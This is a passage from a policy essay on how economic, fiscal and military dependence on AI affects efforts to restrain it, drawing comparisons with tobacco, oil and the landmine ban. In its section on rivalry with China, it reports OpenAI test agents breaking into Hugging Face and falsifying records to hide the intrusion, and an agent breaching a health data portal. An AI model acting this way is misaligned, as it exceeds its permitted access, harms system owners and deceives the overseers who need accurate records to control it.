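Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, takes a position between them. He agrees that AI spending and share prices are fragile, and notes that a single loss of confidence could bring both down. But he does not expect an AI-driven financial crisis, "at least not yet" (Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*). The institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* recommends lower interest rates and help for struggling families, the usual remedies for a recession. Krugman doubts that Congress and the White House could agree on new spending if a bust came within two years.

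The debt makes a recession more likely than Furman's main result suggests, but nobody can say by how much because so much of the borrowing is hard to see. The debt could also lead to an economic bust without any campaign against AI, if lenders decide that the expected revenue will never come.

### The number politicians use

The administration has good political reasons to use the larger figures. Sacks cited his 75 per cent after Goldman Sachs and others had published much lower estimates of AI's contribution. The columnist Matthew Yglesias thinks figures like this explain why the administration presented itself as the industry's greatest friend instead of reassuring voters about electricity prices (Yglesias). Some critics of AI use large figures too, and few politicians on either side gain by saying that the contribution is modest. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez saw the large figures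 as evidence that the economy was dangerously addicted to AI.

A government that overestimates how much economic growth depends on AI makes a similar mistake to a finance ministry that defends all its tobacco revenue when its net fiscal stake is much smaller. A president who believes that restricting AI would halt the economy will resist restrictions just as strongly whether or not he is right. But a mistaken belief may be easier to change than a real dependence, because officials can learn that the loss would be smaller than they thought without first finding another source of growth.

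The real dependence is still large enough to worry a government before an election. In Furman's simulation, the boom lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. If the boom ended, many of the people who would lose money or work live in places that could swing an election, and they would notice their losses sooner than others would notice their gains from lower interest rates.

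Politicians can also draw opposite conclusions from the same dependence. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* argues that widespread bans would put many Americans out of work and damage their retirement savings, even though limits on data centres might be good in the long run. In The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense*, Bernstein says he thinks the economy's reliance on one sector is a reason to slow that sector down. He supports pauses of perhaps six months to a year, which he hopes would give revenue time to catch up with spending, though he admits they would mean fewer construction jobs. Oil importers made a similar argument after the Strait of Hormuz closed, treating their dependence on a risky supply as a reason to need less of it.

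### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI processors and assembles many of the servers that hold them. South Korea makes much of the memory. About three-quarters of American data centre investment goes on imports, so Krugman expects a fall in spending to affect mostly Taiwan and South Korea, according to IBTimes UK. Oxford Economics' *AI investment is giving the US an edge* (2025) found that American spending on computers had also raised exports from Mexico and Vietnam.

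Furman's figures imply that the boom has raised American equipment imports by about 1 per cent of GDP, or somewhat over $300 billion a year. If $100 billion of that comes from Taiwan, perhaps only half counts as Taiwanese output, because Taiwanese companies buy parts from elsewhere and American designers such as Nvidia keep much of the profit. Taiwan's economy produces around $1 trillion a year, so losing that $50 billion would shrink it by about 5 per cent, ten times the first-year slowdown Furman finds for the United States.

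South Korea's economy is roughly twice as large as Taiwan's, so the same loss of orders would hurt it less. But Korean companies have also gained from the rise in memory prices, and a halt would probably lower the price of the chips they sell for phones and ordinary computers.

If an American president restricted data centres at home, much of the loss could fall on workers in Taiwan and South Korea, who have no vote in American elections. Britain was in a similar position when it decided to end opium smoking in its colonies, because most of the cost fell on taxpayers in Singapore, whom British ministers did not have to answer to. An international agreement to limit frontier AI would be harder to reach if it required the Taiwanese and South Korean governments to restrict their own chip exports.

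## Public revenue from AI and proposals for government shareholdings

Tobacco provides about 7 per cent of the Chinese government's revenue, and alcohol once provided a third of the American government's. AI provides nothing comparable yet. The United States has no excise on AI, OpenAI has spent far more than it has earned, and federal tax law favours companies that build data centres. Washington has looked for other ways to share in the industry's gains, first with a levy on chips bound for China and then with proposals to own part of the companies.

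### Taxes on profits and shares

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, is probably the industry's largest taxpayer. In the six months to July 2026, it recorded $23.4 billion of income tax, about three times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, the total would be $47 billion a year, equal to 0.9 per cent of the roughly $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year. This is an upper limit, because the recorded tax includes tax owed to other governments and tax not due until later.

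The same chips reduce the tax bills of the companies that buy them. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates suggest that the five biggest spenders will put about $530 billion into computing equipment in 2026. Deducting it all at once would save them $111 billion at the 21 per cent corporate tax rate. Under an ordinary five-year schedule, they would deduct a fifth of the cost and save $22 billion in the first year. The difference is nearly $90 billion, almost twice Nvidia's annual tax. The true figure is lower because equipment installed abroad doesn't qualify. The companies will also have smaller deductions in later years, but for now the AI boom may well be reducing federal corporate tax receipts.

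Governments also tax shareholders' gains, although tax returns don't record why a share rose. California is especially exposed because it taxes capital gains like wages, at up to 13.3 per cent, and its technology companies pay many employees partly in shares. In January 2026 the governor's budget raised the state's revenue forecast by about $42 billion over three years, largely because investors were enthusiastic about AI. The legislature's budget analysts warned that the stock market looked overheated. If investors lose confidence in AI, California could lose much of this money within a year.

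### The levy on chips sold to China

In August 2025 the US government agreed to grant Nvidia and AMD export licences for certain AI chips in return for 15 per cent of their revenue from selling those chips to China. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. That December, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, and raised the government's share to 25 per cent, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*.

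The 25 per cent charge is meant to tax exports, but it now takes the form of an import tariff. The chips come from factories in Taiwan, and American rules require a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China, so they enter the country on the way. Trump's proclamation of 14 January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), imposes the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups and consumer products, so the tariff applies mainly to chips that will be re-exported. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but Trump ruled that out for these chips.

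So far the levy has raised very little. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of chips under the first arrangement, and 15 per cent of that is $9 million. Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in May that Nvidia had not yet delivered any H200s to the approved buyers. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that shipments were still very small (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then increased, and in the quarter ending 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. Twenty-five per cent of that is $600 million, or about 0.01 per cent of annual federal revenue. The amount collected may be different, because customs officers charge the tariff on a chip's declared import value, not on what the Chinese buyer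 pays.

Nvidia has since stopped these shipments and expects no more for now, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason, but the Chinese government has been restricting imports to get Chinese companies to use domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Chinese approval to enter the mainland. If the tariff had already been paid when they passed through the United States, the US government has collected more than $600 million.

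Even without China's restrictions, the levy would have been a minor source of revenue. American licences let about ten approved customers buy up to 75,000 chips each. At roughly $15,000 a chip, the price implied by an estimate in HotHardware, 750,000 chips would cost about $11.5 billion, and the levy would raise $2.9 billion. This is too little to explain why Washington allowed the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months, arguing that a ban would only help Chinese chipmakers. But the levy gives the government a financial interest in exports that some of its security officials want to stop. Trump has said he told Huang that he wouldn't let Nvidia sell certain chips unless it gave the country "a cut" (Sen, in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia*).

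### Loudoun County

Some local governments depend on AI far more than the federal government does. Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, has the world's largest concentration of data centres and collected roughly $900 million from them in the 2025 fiscal year, or about $2,000 per resident. In 2024 Virginia's legislative auditors found that data centres provided 31 per cent of all local revenue in the most dependent of the counties they examined. The money pays for schools and has helped Loudoun cut the tax rate on homes by more than a third since 2011.

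Most of this money comes from an annual tax on the computers inside the buildings. Loudoun charges about 4.15 per cent of a server's assessed value, which it sets at half the purchase price in the first year and a tenth by the fifth. A company that installs $100 million of servers pays about $2.1 million in the first year and $0.4 million in the fifth. To keep its revenue steady, the county needs companies to go on replacing their equipment. In 2021 it had to fill a gap of about $60 million because the equipment was worth less than its forecasters had expected.

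Loudoun County taxes the servers, but the state of Virginia exempts them from sales tax. The exemption cost the state about $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, well above Loudoun's receipts. Virginia would not have collected all of that without the exemption, because some companies would have built elsewhere. The state's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment depended on it. If that is still true, Virginia's net loss was only about $160 million. If half the data centres would have come anyway, the loss was $800 million, nearly as much as Loudoun gained. The second assumption now seems at least as reasonable, since companies also choose northern Virginia for its cables and its nearness to other data centres. About three dozen states offer similar exemptions, partly because each fears losing projects to the others.

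Loudoun depends on revenue from data centres, but its residents complained for years about noise, power lines and the loss of open land. In March 2025, after these complaints, the county's elected supervisors ended developers' automatic right to build data centres in certain areas. New projects now need the supervisors' approval after a public hearing. The county still collects tax from existing data centres, so it restricted future growth without giving up current revenue, as Colombia did when it stopped awarding oil exploration contracts.

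### Proposals for government shareholdings

The administration's first large shareholding in the chip industry was in Intel, a struggling American company. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over past ties to China. Later that month he announced that the government would buy 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised Intel for chip factories and secure military chips. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

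OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund, to which it would donate shares. In early June 2026, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic did not join the fund proposal, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50% public stake in such companies. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in them.

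In July the Financial Times reported a more specific proposal from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Each leading American developer would put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests some of that state's oil income and pays residents a dividend. According to cash.ch's *Presse*, Altman considered this the best way to share AI's profits with the public. It would also have been useful to OpenAI at a time when officials were delaying the release of new models to examine them, and some Republicans and advisers to Trump wanted stricter regulation.

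In October Trump said he might consider deals with OpenAI and Anthropic like the one with Intel, but he ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies. In late November he said he had also thought about a stake in Nvidia. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia didn't need the government's help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Trump worried that a stake would expose the government to accusations of insider trading, since officials know in advance about export rules that can move Nvidia's share price.

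By early December 2026 the US government had not announced a shareholding in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Nvidia. It did have stakes in 41 other companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The best known are chipmakers, mining companies and US Steel. Cato, a libertarian think tank, says the administration acquired the stakes without congressional approval. Democrats won control of Congress in November and are likely to investigate these stakes in 2027, which makes a large new one harder to arrange.

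### How much a stake would be worth

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a 5 per cent government stake would be worth $42.6 billion. OpenAI pays no dividend, but if it paid shareholders 2 per cent of its value each year, the government would receive about $0.85 billion annually.

| Source | Amount per year | Share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's income tax in all countries | $47 billion | 0.9% |
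| China chip levy, if all approved customers bought their full quota | $2.9 billion | 0.06% |
| 2% dividend on half of OpenAI | $8.5 billion | 0.16% |
| 2% dividend on 5% of OpenAI | $0.85 billion | 0.016% |

The government collects $0.85 billion in about an hour and a half. Divided among 340 million Americans, it would come to $2.50 each. Paying everyone $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion. If the fund held 5 per cent of each company and the companies paid 2 per cent dividends, they would have to be worth $340 trillion in total, more than twice the value of the world's stock markets. With the 50 per cent stakes Sanders proposes, they would still have to be worth $34 trillion.

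The corporate income tax already gives the government a larger claim on profits than a 5 per cent stake would. If an AI company makes a taxable profit of $100, it owes $21 in federal tax. If it then pays the remaining $79 to shareholders, a government with a 5 per cent stake gets about $4. Unlike the tax, a stake lets the government benefit from a rising share price years before the company makes a profit. Trump claims that the Intel investment has already gained $60 billion to $70 billion, which would make the shares worth about eight times what the government paid. But the government cannot spend the gain until it sells. If it sold to fund its spending plans, any campaign that had lowered the share price would reduce the proceeds.

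Taiwan's government already receives dividends from TSMC, an AI supplier that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Its development fund owns about 6 per cent of the company and recently earned a little over $1 billion a year from this stake, around 1 per cent of central government revenue.

### Whether owners would defend the industry

Trump has suggested that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). If he is right, public shareholdings would make the industry harder to delegitimize. People who receive money from an industry have a reason to doubt bad news about it, and a politician who proposed restrictions would seem to threaten everybody's dividend. Officials would have a similar reason to protect the share price. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, compares a government that owns shares to a referee with a stake in one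 of the teams.

But officials may also defend a company in which the government owns no shares. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 over allegations about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former executive of a company accused of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him under pressure from Trump, who called him a "national treasure". The federal government owned no Nvidia shares. Trump personally owned about 370,000 at the end of September, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026) reports that on the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department blacklisted the company accused of those ties. Trump's support for Huang didn't stop his officials from tightening the rules on chip sales.

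Supporters of a public stake can reply that it would give the government some control as well as a claim on the gains, but the control depends on the terms. The government's Intel shares are worth a great deal but give it little say in how Intel operates. In US Steel it has a "golden share", which lets it veto some decisions without owning much of the company. A golden share in an AI developer could let officials block a dangerous training run, and the government would have no dividend to lose by using it. For people who want to restrain frontier AI, that would be better than 5 per cent of the ordinary shares. Even full ownership doesn't guarantee restraint, as China's state tobacco company shows.

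### What Alaska's dividend shows

Alaskans voted to create their Permanent Fund in 1976, and at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties now go into it. The fund has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend since 1982, usually between a few hundred and two thousand dollars. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83 per cent said no. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half in 2016, when oil revenue was low. Two years later he abandoned his campaign for re-election while far behind in the polls. The winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised larger dividends.

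This is strong evidence that people will defend a dividend, but weaker evidence that they will defend the industry that funds it. In 2020 about 58 per cent of Alaskan voters rejected higher taxes on the state's largest oil fields. The dividend may have made voters friendlier to oil companies, but the industry also employs many Alaskans and spent heavily on the campaign.

Alaska's fund also differs from Altman's proposal in what it owns. It invests in shares, bonds and property around the world, so a resident's dividend depends mostly on those investments and only a little on next year's drilling. The state now takes about 5 per cent of the fund's value each year to pay for the dividend and a large part of ordinary public spending. The fund therefore provides revenue replacement, as Norway's does. Altman's fund would start with only shares in AI companies. As long as it held them, a successful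 campaign against frontier AI would reduce everyone's dividend. Recipients would have less reason to defend AI if the fund gradually replaced those shares with other investments.

### Company programmes and foreign state investors

A company can also share some of its gains without giving the government anything. Since 2025, Anthropic's Economic Futures Program has funded research into how AI affects jobs and the economy. Such a programme may improve a company's reputation and make researchers who hope for grants more cautious in their criticism. But the company chooses the recipients and can stop paying. No treasury depends on the money, so the programme does not increase a government's net fiscal stake.

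Foreign governments have been buying shares in AI companies while Washington discusses doing so. In 2024 Abu Dhabi set up MGX, an investment company chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These investments give Abu Dhabi a reason to want American AI companies to stay respectable, but it cannot regulate them or vote in American elections, so its influence comes from the money it can offer. MGX may also help Abu Dhabi, a rentier state, earn part of its future income from AI.

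### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could eventually make every country resemble a rentier state. Governments now have practical reasons to look after their citizens, because educated, healthy people earn more and pay more tax, and a government that mistreats its people may lose their work, money or support. If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply than people, companies would stop hiring them, and governments would get their revenue from the owners of AI. Drago and Laine fear that governments would then have little reason to spend money on schools and hospitals or to respect their citizens' wishes.

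The argument matters for stigma because it implies that public disapproval would have less effect. A government that depended on AI revenue would have more reason to protect the industry, and people who objected could no longer pressure the government by striking. A dividend would give them income but little bargaining power, since whoever controlled the AI could reduce the dividend.

The United States government is still far from depending on AI for revenue. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide about 84 per cent of federal revenue, and the corporate income tax provides less than a tenth. If AI soon replaced many workers, the Treasury would at first lose revenue, which might turn it against the industry.

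Experience with oil also gives the comparison mixed support. Norway's democracy survived its oil wealth, and Drago and Laine recognise that strong institutions help and recommend strengthening democracy before AI replaces workers. Haber and Menaldo's evidence that oil does not generally weaken democracy is only partly reassuring, because even the richest oil states needed people to staff their offices, armies and police. Drago and Laine worry about a government that could replace those people too.

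Oil exporters also get most of their money from foreigners, while an American AI company sells largely to other Americans. If those customers lost their wages, many would stop buying, and so would the businesses that serve them. AI companies could sell more to one another, to the wealthy and to the military, but it isn't clear that these sales could replace the whole consumer market. Voters would also have time to act while some of them still had jobs. A legislature could raise taxes on AI profits and write payments to citizens into law before workers lost their bargaining power.

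## AI as military power, compared with the landmine ban

AI provides so little public revenue that the American government could replace all of it with a modest tax increase. A military advantage is harder to replace, because its value depends on what a rival has. When Singapore's officials planned for the end of opium revenue, they only had to raise the same amount another way, regardless of how much opium French Indochina was selling.

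### When only one country holds back

Suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. The first number in each cell shows how good the outcome is for country A, and the second how good it is for country B.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. A therefore does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both build and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If campaigners persuaded only A's public to reject the weapon, A would hold back while B built, and A's payoff would fall from 1 to 0.

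Now suppose the two countries agree to hold back and let inspectors check. If the inspectors catch one country building, the other builds as well. Write p for the chance that they catch a cheat in time for the other country to respond. The cheat gets 1 if caught and 4 if not:

Expected payoff from cheating = 1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 3p

This is less than 3, the payoff from keeping the agreement, whenever p is more than a third. Inspectors can therefore miss almost two-thirds of cheats and still make cheating the worse choice. They need to catch more if the payoff from building alone is larger. If that payoff were 10, cheating would be the better choice unless they caught at least seven cheats in nine.

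The United States and the Soviet Union made an agreement of this kind in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and let inspectors watch. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### How landmines became disreputable

The campaign against antipersonnel landmines turned much of the world against a weapon that armies were still using. The six organizations that started it in 1992 argued that mines are set off by children as well as soldiers and may go on killing for decades after a war. Commanders valued mines as a cheap way to slow an attack, although some doubted they were worth much. The International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned a study of 26 conflicts, which found little evidence that antipersonnel mines had decided any of them. In 1996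 fifteen retired American commanders told President Clinton that the United States could responsibly give them up.

Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could have blocked a treaty. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa. Its members may not use, make, store or trade antipersonnel mines, and they have four years to destroy their stocks.

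The United States stayed out of the landmine ban after the other governments refused it two exceptions. It wanted to keep mines in Korea and the small mines it packs with anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing the larger ones. Russia and China said they needed mines to guard their long land borders. Petrova found that the norm spread quickly without these three countries.

The payoff table helps to explain why. A mine mostly protects the ground it lies in, so a country that gives up mines loses about as much protection whether or not its neighbour keeps them. For most countries in the 1990s that loss was small, and a government that cared about its reputation could accept it without waiting for a rival to do the same. This is also why the treaty could rely mainly on its members' annual reports instead of a permanent inspectorate.

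Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Some countries outside the treaty also changed their practices. China stopped exporting mines and destroyed many old ones. The United States banned exports in 1992, has laid almost no antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and became the largest funder of mine clearance. Its policy has been less consistent. President Obama limited the use of mines to Korea, Trump removed the limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 but sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. Better weapons, as well as stigma, may partly explain American restraint, since an army with guided missiles needs mines less.

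Russia changed least. It laid mines in Chechnya and has used them on a very large scale in Ukraine since 2022. The number of people killed or injured worldwide by mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, then rose to about 6,000 in 2024.

The landmine treaty banned antipersonnel mines but didn't restrict the rest of the arms industry. It doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines or mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. When Human Rights Watch asked 47 American companies to stop making parts for antipersonnel mines, 17 agreed, including Motorola, which gave up a tiny part of its business. Companies could still sell missiles and radar to the same armies, and few people thought worse of them for doing so. The ban is therefore a good precedent for stigmatizing one military use of AI, but not for stigmatizing the companies that develop AI.

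### Why Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left

Finland joined the landmine treaty only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. In June 2025 its parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their governments said the threat had grown since Russia invaded Ukraine. Finland's president pointed out that Russia was outside the treaty and used mines ruthlessly. Ukraine, which was a member when Russia invaded, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations.

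The neighbours of Russia that left the treaty had come to think an invasion much more likely, which made it riskier to do without mines. Russia's refusal to join can't by itself explain when they left, because Russia had been outside the treaty all along. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, warned that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines and make it easier for armies elsewhere to use them.

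About 160 countries remain in the landmine ban treaty, and those that left still seem to feel some of the stigma. The countries that left promised to protect civilians and use mines responsibly, assurances that governments seldom feel they have to give about artillery. But for a country that expects an invasion, the stigma was too weak to outweigh the modest military value of mines. Many officials expect AI to be far more valuable.

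### What the American military wants from AI

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, adopted a strategy of becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told commanders in the strategy memorandum that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He ordered officials to have the newest models in use within 30 days of public release. He also told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

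Hegseth set up seven projects to lead the military's use of AI. One develops AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for work ranging from planning a campaign to the steps between finding a target and striking it. Another aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons "in hours not years". A third, GenAI.mil, offers AI models to all three million Department of War staff. The department's announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, lists Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the models. In the Department of the Air Force's later *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the secretary of the air force, Troy Meink, calls AI essential to air and space dominance.

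These documents show how much officials want to rely on AI, which may be more than they do now. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a National Defense University analysis by Annett and Giordano, reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, thinks the department has historically used too little AI.

The Pentagon also pays for very little of the technology. In the summer of 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The full $800 million, if spent in one year, would be less than 0.1 per cent of the defence budget. Hegseth's memorandum instead relies on the "hundreds of billions" that private companies are investing. Landmines had no civilian customers, so a campaign against them could not hurt a civilian industry. A campaign that frightened private investors away from AI would also slow development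 of the models the Pentagon wants.

The US military has reportedly used frontier AI in at least two operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that it used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon also used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran. By then, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute over how the military could use Claude.

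### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the military prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the court's opinion. Hegseth's January memorandum required every AI contract to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept this term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

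On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors also had reason to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against him under the first, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but her ruling stopped the government from punishing the company more widely for refusing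 the terms and criticizing them in public.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the one in Washington covers "any person", so the Pentagon didn't have to show that Anthropic meant harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that two incidents persuaded the majority. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it declined to answer, and Anthropic had complained that a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's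 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later fixed the refusals.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed several panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force for now.

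The two sides describe the limits differently. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a far broader set of limits than the two prohibitions in the court's opinion. If the opinion is right, Anthropic's request resembled the landmine treaty, because it would have banned particular uses and let other military sales continue. The Pentagon treated even this limited request as a threat to national security.

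The dispute also shows that the Pentagon does not depend on any one developer. It could exclude Anthropic because Google, xAI and others would still sell to it. A company that refuses military work on principle may therefore lose the business without changing what the military does, just as a country in the payoff table can gain nothing by holding back alone. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, but the government's label did not deter investors. According to Adevărul, the company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, more than any company before it.

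### The argument from rivalry with China

Trump made the argument on 20 November 2026, when he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for all AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the same day that "we must stay ahead", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said America's best defence was for its own laboratories to remain at the frontier. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump had promised in Shenzhen that week to oppose "any form of globalist regulation".

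The argument is strong if AI gives the winner a lasting advantage. In the example, the payoff for building alone would then be closer to 10 than to 4, and an agreement would need very good inspections. Officials also have some reason to expect China to keep developing AI, since its government has made AI part of its economic plans. The Atlantic Council's Kitsch Liao told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

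But the United States has options between racing China and surrendering to it. Its restrictions on chip sales are meant to slow China without slowing American companies. If they work, the United States can slow down somewhat without losing its lead, and Trump himself says that it is ahead "by a lot". He has also said that he would accept "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That objection is based on growth dependence and would apply even if China had no AI industry.

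The argument also assumes that the country that builds the most powerful AI will control it. In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying records. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Militaries want weapons they can control, so they have their own reasons to worry about such incidents. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are.

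A shared fear of losing control would change the payoffs. Suppose both governments think that if either builds the weapon, both face a risk as bad as losing 2 points. Holding back together is still worth 3 to each, but building alone is now worth only 2. If both build, each gets −1, and a country that holds back while its rival builds gets −2. Neither country would now gain by cheating if it expected the other to hold back. Each would still build if it expected its rival to build, so both need reassurance. This works only if both governments take the danger seriously, and a leader who thinks that only the other side's laboratories are careless will go on building.

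Most of what the Pentagon has announced also doesn't require superintelligence. Existing models can summarize intelligence reports, write software and help to plan supplies, and a much smaller model is enough for a drone to recognize a tank. A government could therefore stop pursuing superintelligence and keep most of these uses. Hegseth's 30-day rule is an obstacle, because it ties the military to whatever the companies release next. A general who expects China to have a better model next year will also not be content with this year's. An agreement that held both countries at the same level would address that concern, but a promise by the United States alone would not.

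### The talks between Washington and Beijing

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held their first talks of 2026 on AI safety in September, while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI.

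The US-China AI incident channel could keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack, as it might if an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid. But investor Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* how the two sides will define an incident and who will answer at each end. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents to them.

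Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

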